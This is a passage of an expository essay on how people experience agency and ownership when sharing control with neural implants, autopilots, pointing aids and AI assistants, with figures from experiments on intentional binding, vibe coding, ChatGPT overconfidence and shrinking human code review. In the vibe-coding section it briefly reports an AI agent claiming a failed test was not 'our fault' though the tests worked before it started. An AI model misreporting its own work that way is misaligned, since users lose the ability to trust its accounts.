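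An obvious objection is that people make agreements so that they will keep them later. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors don't normally hold a competent patient to an advance directive after she has changed her mind. That is a good reply, but it makes the merging almost irrelevant, because a competent patient who regards her implant as a gadget can also change her mind about having surgery. The feeling of merging may show how much a patient stands to lose, but doctors should ask her whether she still wants the surgery even if she doesn't have that feeling.

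*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a 2025 review, objects to the idea of "forced explantation" when doctors remove an implant for medical reasons, saying that it seems to overlook their duty to do no unnecessary harm. This objection is more convincing when an implant is infected than when the company has gone out of business, since in the second case the patient may consent to removal only because nobody offers her an acceptable alternative.

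Zhao and Lin propose that patients should not automatically lose the device when they leave a study. Hospitals would discuss consent again at set points, such as when the patient has learned to use the device and when the trial is about to end. If she had come to experience it as part of herself, she would keep it by default, after an ethics committee had considered whether that was safe, what she wanted, and whether anyone could maintain it. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that an old implant can cause infection, lose its manufacturer's support, or get in the way of a better one.

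Supporting a warning device involves more than batteries. Many patients' algorithms needed retraining about every four months, and unlike the organ in Ienca's comparison, the device depended on a company to do this. If a patient had kept her implant after NeuroVista closed, the lights might have kept working while the warnings became less accurate, and she couldn't have known this from feeling that the device was part of her.

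Zhao and Lin's procedure covers malfunctions and software updates, but it has no step for checking how often the device's advice has been right. Before deciding whether to keep a warning implant, a patient should know how many of her seizures it missed, how much of the time it showed red, and whether a replacement is available. Stirling, Maturana and colleagues have since worked on forecasting seizures with electrodes under the scalp (*Seizure Forecasting Using a Novel Sub-Scalp Ultra-Long Term EEG Monitoring System*, 2021). This would spare patients an operation on the surface of the brain.

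## Pilots and computer users who share control with automation

Unlike the implant in the epilepsy trial, which warned its users and left them to act, an autopilot acts itself. A pilot who selects a new heading causes the turn in one sense, but the autopilot does the steering. If asked whether she was in control, she may report what she felt, what she knows about autopilots, or what she thinks a pilot ought to say. Psychologists have therefore looked for a measure of agency that doesn't rely on asking. In research on automation, they have mostly used a mistake people make in judging time.

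### An error of 43 milliseconds

If you press a button and hear a beep a moment later, the press and the beep will probably seem closer together than they were. Patrick Haggard and colleagues described this effect in 2002 and called it intentional binding. They also found that when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the beep seemed further apart. Many researchers have since measured agency indirectly by how much closer together an action and its result seem, taking a larger effect to mean a stronger feeling of having acted.

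In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) explain how to measure this experience. A volunteer watches a small clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. She presses a button whenever she likes, hears a beep 250 milliseconds later, and reports where the hand was at the press or at the beep. People misjudge the time of single events too, so she also reports the time of presses with no beep and beeps with no press.

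Among 18 volunteers, a press that caused a beep seemed to happen 6.81 milliseconds later than a press that didn't. The beep seemed to come 36.11 milliseconds earlier than a beep on its own. These shifts add up to 42.92 milliseconds of binding, so the 250-millisecond gap between press and beep seemed to last about 207 milliseconds. On the clock face, the combined shift is an angle of about 6 degrees, the distance between neighboring minute marks on an ordinary clock.

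The volunteers also triggered the beep by tapping their own forearm, where a microphone picked up the tap. Binding rose to 109 milliseconds, and Coyle and colleagues concluded that people feel more agency when they tap their skin than when they press a button. Bergström et al. (2022) cite two studies with this result, but note that it is unclear whether objective measures such as binding and people's own ratings concern the same sense of control.

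People can't watch a clock while they have to look at something else, so experimenters ask them to estimate the time between their action and its effect, and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. This method is less robust than the clock, but people can give estimates while flying a simulated aircraft.

### Giving up the flying in steps

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of whom were pilots or had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. The computer always detected the conflict, and at higher levels of automation it took over these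 three steps one at a time.

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, although participants believed the delay could be anything up to three seconds. They estimated the delay after each of 36 conflicts. After each level, they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

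With each step that the computer took over, the estimates got longer and the ratings fell. At the shortest delay, however, automation made no significant difference to the estimates. This is odd because binding in simple button experiments is supposed to work best over short gaps. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) report in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* that Haggard's original effect broke down beyond 650 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the right delay depends on the task.

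The ratings are less surprising than the estimates, because someone who only watched the computer resolve a conflict ought to say that she didn't cause the manoeuvre, whatever she felt. The estimates are more interesting. At the three lower levels, the same press started the same manoeuvre and only the amount of work beforehand differed, but the wait afterwards seemed longer when people had done less. They may have paid more attention to the wait because they had less to do.

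Berberian and colleagues also report that the two measures were closely related, with an average within-person correlation of −0.84. This is weaker evidence that both measure agency than it seems, because each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation. Any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate across four levels, so boredom would probably have correlated about as strongly with either measure.

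Coyle and colleagues found a less gradual decline in a second experiment. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit one of two targets on a screen, and each hit caused a beep after a short delay. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target at one of four strengths. At the highest strength, the pointer kept moving to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

| Help from the software | Average error in estimating the delay |
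|---|---|
| None | −16.78 ms |
| Mild | −16.32 ms |
| Medium | +9.93 ms |
| High | +4.53 ms |

Mild help made no difference to people's estimates of the delay, although their comments suggest that they had noticed the help. The estimates rose by 26 milliseconds between mild and medium help, and then stayed about the same. Coyle and colleagues think there may be a "sweet spot" where a computer can help people without weakening their sense of agency. They may be right, but the rise was only about 6% of the real delays, which averaged 417 milliseconds, and the overall difference between the four levels only just reached significance (*p* = 0.05).

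Both experiments give some support to the idea that automation weakens agency, though a pointing task doesn't replicate a flying task. Limerick and colleagues describe a third experiment, by Kumar and Srinivasan, that complicates this idea. Participants steered towards targets with a joystick while the experimenters varied how much control participants had. When participants missed the target, binding fell as automation increased, as expected. When they hit it, the pattern was different, so success may make up for some of the lost control.

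### Help that throws commands away

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, made people more successful at a task by secretly ignoring some of their commands. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square. Each tap of the left or right key turned the dot 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. The students knew that the dot might respond late or get out of control, but not that the computer was helping.

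Suppose the dot is pointing 20 degrees to the left of the square. Two taps on the right key would put it on course. But with a delay of 700 milliseconds, the dot travels almost 9 centimetres before it responds, and a student who sees nothing happen may tap twice more. Those extra taps would turn the dot 20 degrees too far without help, but when the computer is helping, it drops them and the dot heads straight for the square. The student can't easily tell that half of her commands were dropped, because the two that worked also took effect late.

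The computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay (100 milliseconds), 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest, but only one student noticed. At the two longer delays, the computer's help made students faster, and they rated the dot as more under their control than when the computer obeyed every command. At the shortest delay, the help improved neither their speed nor their ratings.

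The students still took their own finger movements into account when they rated their control. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, they did at least as well as they did with no help and a 100-millisecond delay, but they gave lower ratings. Overall, the ratings were more strongly related to delay than to help, with average correlations of −0.38 and 0.14. Wen and colleagues conclude that people judge control by results when they can't easily match each action to its effect.

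The students rated how far they felt that the dot was "under their control", and whether they were wrong depends on what that means. A dot that goes where you want is under your control in an ordinary sense, just as a car with power steering is. But if the question is whose commands the dot obeyed, the students' ratings went up when their actual share of the commands went down by about 42%.

Two other experiments suggest that people take credit for success fairly readily. In one by Metcalfe and Greene, which Wen and colleagues describe, people played a game in which they tried to catch falling letters. In one condition, the computer counted a catch when they only got close. They felt more in control when their scores rose, even though they knew that some of the improvement was not their doing. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe,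 2018) describes a task in which people steered a dot to a target that kept changing colour unpredictably. The target's colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success. Steering felt much the same either way, but people gave higher ratings of control after a success. This supports Wen's explanation, though it does not replicate her experiment, because nobody received hidden help.

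Help doesn't always produce this effect. In Collier's 2025 experiment, people steering a robot arm with a joystick did better with software assistance but felt less agency. The kind of help probably explains the difference, because added commands are easier to notice than missing ones. Collier's software added commands of its own, while Wen's only removed commands, so the student had asked for every turn the dot made.

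The same may apply to driving, which Wen and colleagues give as an example of continuous action. A system that turns the wheel under a driver's hands is more like Collier's robot, and the driver would probably feel it taking over. One that quietly filters out her overcorrections is more like Wen's dot, and she might think she had become a smoother driver.

### Agency, or just cause and effect?

All of the conclusions from time estimates assume that binding measures agency, but some psychologists think it measures something simpler. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the researchers involved, explains the alternative, "causal binding". On this account, when the brain infers that one event caused another, or that both have a common cause, we perceive them as closer together in time and space. A voluntary press and its beep are one example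 of this, and intention has no special role.

The post describes an experiment led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom in which volunteers in virtual reality pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. Each time, they felt a vibration and then heard a tone. Watching the hand made the gap before the tone seem shorter by as much as pressing the button did, and both shortened it more than seeing the button move by itself. But in a follow-up, people said they felt more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand.

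In an earlier study that pointed the same way, Buehner (2015) repeated Haggard's experiment with a machine that pushed people's fingers onto the key, and found that binding was weaker but still present. The magnetic pulse result also supports the original theory less than it seems to. If binding comes from intention, an unintended twitch should not change the perceived timing, but the pulse made the twitch and the beep seem further apart. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) argues that causal inference explains this reversed effect better than intention does.

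Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, defend the original theory. They suspected that Suzuki's result came from guessing. People who are unsure how long a gap was tend to guess near the middle of the gaps they have recently experienced, which could hide a difference between pressing and watching. To reduce this guessing, Wiesing and Zimmermann presented all the gaps of one length together. The real gaps averaged 467 milliseconds. Their 26 volunteers estimated 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when they watched the virtual hand.

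That is a clear difference in favour of pressing, but a second experiment did not support their explanation of it. They mixed up the gaps as Suzuki had, which should have brought the guessing back and weakened the difference, but pressing still produced more binding than watching. A direct replication also failed to reproduce Suzuki's findings. FORRT's record of replication attempts, *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, lists this paper as the only attempt and its outcome as failed.

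The best-known evidence against intentional binding has not held up, and nobody knows quite why it came out as it did. But Wiesing and Zimmermann haven't shown that intention causes binding. Someone who presses a button also feels her finger move, which is good evidence that she caused the tone, so both theories can explain why pressing produces more binding than watching. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) objects that earlier experiments mixed up intention with other possible causes of binding in this way. It reports a comparison designed to separate them, which found no evidence for intentional binding.

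The newest work makes the measure look less dependable and does not settle what it measures. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) argues that it is a misinterpretation to treat binding as a measure of an implicit sense of agency. It also warns that underestimating a gap is not binding in itself, since binding is a difference between two conditions. Wiesing and Zimmermann's volunteers, for instance, underestimated the gap even when the button moved by itself. So in Coyle's pointing task, only the size of the change in errors is meaningful, and the switch from negative to positive errors does not show that agency disappeared.

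In one experiment in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), passive presses shortened the perceived gap more than active ones at delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds. The paper takes this to mean that the participants had no implicit sense of agency. It could equally mean that the measure had failed, since participants made the active presses themselves.

How people report the time gap can also change the result. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which some people typed an estimate of the gap and others reproduced it by pressing a key twice. The two methods often gave opposite patterns. Online experiments produce messy data, and the team had to exclude 74 of its 210 participants, so a laboratory study might give more reliable results. The researchers recommend particular caution about online results.

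*Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding weakens as people learn a task. Better performance, however, generally goes with stronger ratings of agency. If the same happened in flight training, an airline that used binding to monitor trainees might conclude that they felt less in control as they progressed.

Binding would be even less suitable for assessing a single pilot. In the conference abstract *Intentional binding: an unintentional artifact?*, a group of 35 people showed the usual effect on average, but 20 of them (15 in another version of the abstract) shifted the perceived time of either the action or its outcome in the wrong direction. Coyle's button experiment suggests a similar pattern. The perceived time of the press shifted by an average of 6.81 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 45.6, and that of the beep by 36.11, with a standard deviation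 of 45.46. If the shifts follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, about 56% of people would have at least one shift in the wrong direction, even if they all felt that they were pressing the button themselves.

If binding is about cause and effect, the longer estimates in the flight experiment may mean that participants saw their button press as less of a cause when the computer had already chosen the heading. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019), a review, interprets the longer estimates as showing that automation weakens both people's perception of causes and their sense of agency. The ratings also fell with automation, and they don't depend on how binding is interpreted.

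### Two people in one body

The partner in shared control can be another person. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Wegner in which a volunteer stood in front of a mirror while someone behind her stretched out their arms where hers would have been. When she heard each instruction before the arms carried it out, she knew what movement to expect and reported some control over the arms, even though she hadn't moved.

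In some virtual reality experiments, two people share one virtual body. Software moves the body according to a weighted average of their movements, much as Collier's software blended a person's commands with a robot's. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *One Body, Two Minds* that people feel more agency when their own movements have more weight.

Zhou and colleagues instead divided the work between two people. The host walked around with an extra pair of virtual arms on their back, and a remote guest operated those arms. At first, the guest's camera stayed at the host's head. All five pairs who tried this had trouble when the host walked. One guest said it "felt like the hands lagged behind what I wanted to do", and a host remembered a guest calling out "wait". Guests often failed to grasp things just after the host set off.

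In the main study, 24 pairs tried two alternative views that the guest could switch to: a steady window showing the view from the host's head, and a free camera outside the body. The steady window was better for embodiment. With the outside camera, pairs made fewer errors in a factory task and took about as long. Guests found it more tiring, although their heart rhythms suggested less stress. The arms were virtual, so nobody had to handle a real robot's weight or delay, but the result fits the preference of Louca's remote-arm operators for an outside camera.

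People may also share agency more readily with a person than with a computer. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall that Limerick and colleagues describe, each volunteer and a hidden partner pressed keys to make a tone, and the volunteer then learned who had caused it. Volunteers showed binding with a human partner, whoever had caused the tone, but none with a computer partner, even when they knew they had caused it themselves. Obhi and Hall think that people form a sense of "we" with another person but not with a machine. If they are right, and if binding measures agency, there is reason to take "we acted as one" less literally when an operator says it about software.

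### Who feels responsible

Berberian and colleagues write that airline passengers hope the pilot "feels in personal control of the aircraft". They suggest their work could lead to guidelines for boosting this feeling, and plan to test whether it goes with better performance. That test matters more than the guidelines, because Wen's work with students shows that an engineer could boost the feeling by making the software discard the pilot's mistakes without telling her. She would feel more in control while having less control, at least until the software stopped helping.

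*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) reports that some researchers believe losing the sense of agency is one reason people struggle to take over when automation fails. This is a reasonable argument for keeping operators involved by giving them something to do. A sense of agency that comes from hidden help wouldn't leave a pilot any better prepared to fly without that help.

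An operator can also be responsible for much more than she feels responsible for. At the third level of the flight experiment, the computer chose and set the heading and the operator only pressed the button. She could have stopped any manoeuvre by refusing to press it, but she felt that she had caused less than when she chose the heading herself. Limerick and colleagues point out that organisations hold people in this position responsible when a semi-automated system fails.

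This also happens between people. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review, describes experiments in which one person ordered another to do something. The person who obeyed felt less agency than when choosing freely, and the person who gave the order felt less than when acting alone. So each had some reason to feel that the other had done it. People also felt less agency when they had fewer options, and a supervisor who can only accept or reject a computer's plan has only two options.

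An investigator who wanted to know how much of a flight the pilot controlled would do better to check the record of commands, which would show the commands she gave, those the software changed or ignored, and the software's proposals she accepted. Wen and colleagues knew that the computer had ignored half of the key presses at the longest delay because they had counted them. The students' ratings alone would have suggested that the computer was carrying out their commands better than before.

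## People who write, reason and program with AI assistants

Wen and colleagues could count the key presses that their computer had ignored. Working out who contributed what is harder when someone writes a report with an AI assistant, a program that uses a language model to answer plain-language requests with text or code. The chat log shows which sentences came from the assistant, but not whether the writer would have thought of the same argument without it. She may come to regard the assistant's knowledge as her own, or feel that none of the report is hers and still put her name on it.

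### "Sort of intoxicating"

Some of the fullest accounts come from programmers. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for telling a language model what a program should do, trying the result, and paying little attention to the code. For *Good Vibrations?* (2025), Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues analysed 46 Reddit discussions and 88 LinkedIn posts about vibe coding and interviewed 11 people who had tried it. Many described flow and joy. One interviewee, who had programmed for over 40 years, said it "brings back the joy of programming". Another found it "sort of intoxicating" to leave so many decisions to the software.

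Csikszentmihalyi's climber was in flow because she was doing something difficult well. With vibe coding it is less clear whose skill is involved, since one interviewee said the language model "is leading the process". Pimenova and colleagues propose that trust keeps the flow going, because stopping to read code interrupts it. Some programmers read every line anyway. Others ask an AI to look for faults in the code, which keeps them moving but means they rely on AI both to write the code and to check it. One commenter "got too deep in the vibe" and ended up with 30 changed files and hours of work not yet saved to the project's history.

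Most of these programmers described the AI as a companion. One interviewee called it "a thought partner", which is closer to Mrs Edlinger's "friendly helper" than to Nicole's arm. But another complained that an AI agent had reported a failed test as not "our fault", although the tests had worked before the agent started. Many people reserved vibe coding for weekend projects, and some warned against using it for anything involving passwords. If they do as they say, their trust is at least partly calibrated.

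Over 70% of developers in a 2026 survey reported using AI daily, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), but there seems to be no good estimate of how many of them feel that the AI is part of how they think. Pimenova and colleagues probably over-represent enthusiasts, because they looked for posts about vibe coding and about half of the LinkedIn posts they collected were among the most liked.

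*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, counts 69 cases of AI as a tool outside the self, 88 as a partner, 54 as a mirror for self-reflection, and 24 as an extension that represents the user to other people. These counts show what researchers have chosen to build and study, and users may feel differently about the same systems.

The most extreme description of merging appears in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models. One of its categories is for users who can't distinguish their own thoughts or voice from the AI's, with the example "I don't know where my thoughts end and yours begin anymore." This example seems to have been written as a guide for sorting conversations rather than by a user, and the examples around it are mostly about companionship, so it tells us little about people at work.

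### Circles and questionnaires

Psychologists can measure closeness by showing a person seven pairs of circles, from separate or barely touching to almost completely overlapping, and asking which pair best represents her and her partner. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) adapts this measure, called Inclusion of Other in the Self, to people with AI companions. Because people answer by choosing a picture, they are less likely to repeat a phrase like "merged" or "part of me" that they picked up from colleagues, as a Reaper squadron's sensor operators may have done.

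However, the same pair of circles can mean different things. Participants in that study regarded their AIs as spouses, friends, therapists or assistants. Someone who chooses heavily overlapping circles for an AI spouse probably means affection, while someone who chooses them for an assistant may mean that she can no longer tell which ideas were hers.

Researchers who study technology at work more often use the idea of IT identity, from Carter and Grover (2015). *Beyond the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT, explains that people have an IT identity when they see a technology as a way to express themselves and as indispensable to their sense of who they are. Carter's questionnaire covers feeling connected to the technology, feeling energised by it, and depending on it. The total score is awkward for studying reliance because people get some of their points for saying that they depend on the technology.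 If people with high scores rely more on ChatGPT, part of that link comes from how the score is built.

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's answers about trusting these systems fell into two related but distinct groups, labelled closeness and reliance. Closeness covers feelings towards the system, and reliance covers beliefs about whether it can give accurate and dependable answers. So a person can feel close to an assistant without thinking it especially accurate. "Reliance" here is still an opinion about the machine, so in Lee and See's terms it is nearer to trust than to reliance.

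*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) likewise uses separate sets of questions to measure people's dependence on a language model for things like memory and decisions, and their trust in its accuracy and handling of data. These questionnaires could show whether people who identify with an assistant say they trust it more. Researchers would have to watch those people use the assistant to find out whether they check its output less.

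Some writers think the identification is justified. *Position* (2026), a paper on "AI as Part of Self", treats AI as an extension of the mind, much as some philosophers regard a brain implant. Even if that is right, part of a person's mind can be mistaken, as when someone misremembers a phone number.

### Borrowed knowledge

People were taking credit for a machine's knowledge before chatbots became popular. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked people to explain everyday things such as how a zip works. Some looked up the explanations online and others did not. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, though they could not simply have learned the answers, because their searches had been about other things.

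Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found that people who answered general-knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later quiz without the internet. Ward suggested that online search is so quick and smooth that people do not notice where their own knowledge ends. Heidegger's carpenter similarly stops noticing the hammer while the work goes well.

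A language model could make the mistake even easier, because the user gets a finished explanation instead of a list of websites with other people's names on them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a pattern that some researchers call "metacognitive laziness" (metacognition is keeping track of one's own thinking). People normally check their reasoning when a problem feels difficult. Instant, fluent answers remove that feeling, so people, especially novices, accept the answers without checking them.

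*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an experiment similar to Ward's quiz. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and did not realise that they had done worse. They may have mistaken the model's knowledge for their own, but the paper also notes that learners generally overestimate their understanding when they practise with help that they won't have in the test. A student could make the same mistake after practising with an answer book, without feeling merged with the book, so the result doesn't show that these students felt merged with the model.

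### What people thought the AI had added

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared what people gained from using ChatGPT with what they thought they had gained. The researchers asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved, how many they would have solved alone, and how many ChatGPT would have solved alone. The comparison group was 3,543 people who had worked on the same problems without help in an earlier study.

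| Problems solved, out of 20 | Measured | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 |
| Person alone | 9.45 (the earlier study) | 11.61 |
| Gain from ChatGPT | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 | 17.74 |

ChatGPT did help participants, but they thought it helped about 39% more than it did. They also overestimated their total score by 3.5 problems. On these figures, about 2.2 of those problems come from overrating what they could do alone and 1.4 from overrating what ChatGPT added, so more than half of the error may be ordinary overconfidence. The split is rough because the unaided scores came from other people, who may have been worse at logic.

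The last row of the table best shows whether these people had taken ChatGPT's ability for their own. They thought ChatGPT would have done slightly better without them. A few people must have guessed more than 20, given how widely the guesses vary, but the groups without such guesses also put ChatGPT at about 18. Someone who believes this trusts the machine too much and expects her own score to benefit, but she is not claiming its ability as hers. ChatGPT did score slightly higher alone than people scored with it, though both did much worse than participants believed.

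Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. A user who rechecked only the answers she doubted would miss most of her mistakes. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants rarely asked ChatGPT more than once about a problem, and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

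*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment that addressed some weaknesses of the first. It had 452 participants, including a group who worked without AI, and offered a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. People with AI again scored higher than people without it, and again overestimated their scores.

In the first experiment, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Two other kinds of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link with overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", a claim that needs some care given these results.

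Dolan also writes that weak and strong performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts when they used AI. But in the raw figures, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues base their conclusion that the bias is uniform on a statistical model that allows for noise and for the fact that someone who solves 16 problems can overestimate by at most four.

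### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a larger gap between believed and measured performance. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

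Suppose a developer took two hours to finish a task with AI. By METR's measurement, she would have taken about an hour and 41 minutes without it. If she believed that AI had cut her time by 20%, she would have guessed that the task would take two and a half hours without it. Like the people solving logic problems, she would have overestimated the tool's contribution, which is different from feeling that the tool was part of her.

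The slowdown may not apply to AI tools in 2026. METR started another experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out no effect.

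METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the experiment left out much of the work for which AI was most useful. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made tasks harder to time.

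The follow-up does not compare believed and measured speed again, though METR still calls developers' own reports of large speedups potentially "quite unreliable". The gap between the two could shrink even if developers become no better at judging their speed. If AI now saves a developer 18% of her time, her old guess of 20% is nearly right. Similarly, a person who expects 17 right answers out of 20 logic problems from any assistant will be overconfident with a poor one and well calibrated with a good one, and may not notice if the good one gets worse.

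The refusals show dependence in what people did as well as in what they said. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. That comparison suggests a strong attachment to a service, but people don't usually experience a service as part of themselves.

### Whose postcard is it?

Many people who use AI to write feel that the result is not theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to create postcards to a friend as if they were visiting New York. Each person wrote one postcard without AI, edited one that GPT-3 (an early large language model) had drafted, chose one from several drafts, and simply received one. They uploaded the postcards to a blog-like website, where they could type anything in the author field.

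The researchers then asked who each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI". People rated all three kinds of AI postcard much nearer the AI end than the postcards they had written themselves. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned AI as an author. Most of the others put their own name.

Participants felt more in control when they edited a draft than when they chose or received one, but their ownership ratings did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Draxler and colleagues conclude from this experiment and a larger one with 96 people that more influence over a text strengthens the sense of owning it. In the larger experiment, people who believed a human ghostwriter had written the text were more likely to say it belonged to the ghostwriter than people who believed an AI had written it.

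The question "To whom should this text belong?" is about fairness, so it may not capture how people felt. They also had little reason to feel attached to a postcard about a trip they hadn't taken. But He and colleagues cite similar evidence from programming, where research found that AI-generated code weakens developers' ownership and understanding of it.

People can feel that a text is theirs, claim credit for it, or accept responsibility for it without doing the other two. Most of the postcard writers claimed credit without much feeling of ownership. A programmer in Pimenova's study did the same but was less comfortable about it, saying it felt like "living a lie" when people thought the programmer was an amazing coder. Some people said they didn't mention the AI because it was just a tool for saying what the writer wants to say, while others worried that a friend would be offended. Of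 the 30, 17 thought disclosure should not be compulsory and 13 thought it should.

Participants mentioned responsibility less often. One thought it was fine not to mention AI as long as the user reviewed the text before sending it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets a stricter rule for scientific papers. An author must have made a significant contribution, written or critically revised the work, approved the final version, and taken responsibility for all of it, whether or not the words feel like the author's own.

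The third of these should matter most for oversight. An editor who has to answer for an article has good reason to check its facts, even though she would never say the article was part of her. The postcards can't show whether people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a text, because an error such as GPT-3 putting the Empire State Building on the wrong street would do no harm.

### More code than people can read

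At software companies, a colleague usually checks a programmer's work. The programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which someone else can read and comment on before it becomes part of the product. In a study of a mid-sized company, He and colleagues examined what happened to these reviews. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had given engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed, with the help of AI.

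The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

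The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Combined with the growth in volume, these changes give roughly the following figures for every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle.

| What people did with the pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
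| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up, and about nine times as many were merged without any human review. Approval without a comment is hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have approved the code without reading it.

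AI tools did much of the remaining review, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Some of these tools may catch faults that a tired human reviewer would miss, though He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate them.

The details point more to a shortage of time than to programmers' trust in AI. Reviewers were apparently not approving code just because an AI had written it. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to completion.

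The study by He and colleagues used records and did not ask developers how they felt, so it can't show whether those who felt at one with the AI reviewed less. A programmer's flow may also burden a colleague more than it burdens her, since she can produce code all afternoon without interruption and the colleague then has to read it. An interviewee in Pimenova's study said that answering one colleague's pull requests felt like "talking to Claude through a person" (Claude is an AI assistant).

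The drop in human review did not produce an obvious rise in faults. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, programmers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem with it, so these figures would not include undiscovered security holes or code that works now but that no one will understand when it has to change.

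The evidence also comes from only one company, which had generous budgets for AI and a boss who wanted more pull requests. Other companies may have kept up with reviews better or had less to review. He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer, and keeping track of the code that people no longer review.

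## Testing whether an operator still catches the machine's errors

He and colleagues could count the code changes a person had reviewed, but not the faults the reviewers had missed, because that requires knowing where the faults are.

Asking the reviewers how much they trusted the AI would not have supplied the number. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper about a new questionnaire, cites a study in which people who trusted an automated system more monitored it less effectively. But in Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, scores on a complacency questionnaire were related to monitoring in the opposite direction from the one expected. Individual answers can also be hard to interpret. A student quoted in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students who relied on AI, didn't trust it completely, "but it has better knowledge than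 me". A person could say that whether they checked everything or nothing.

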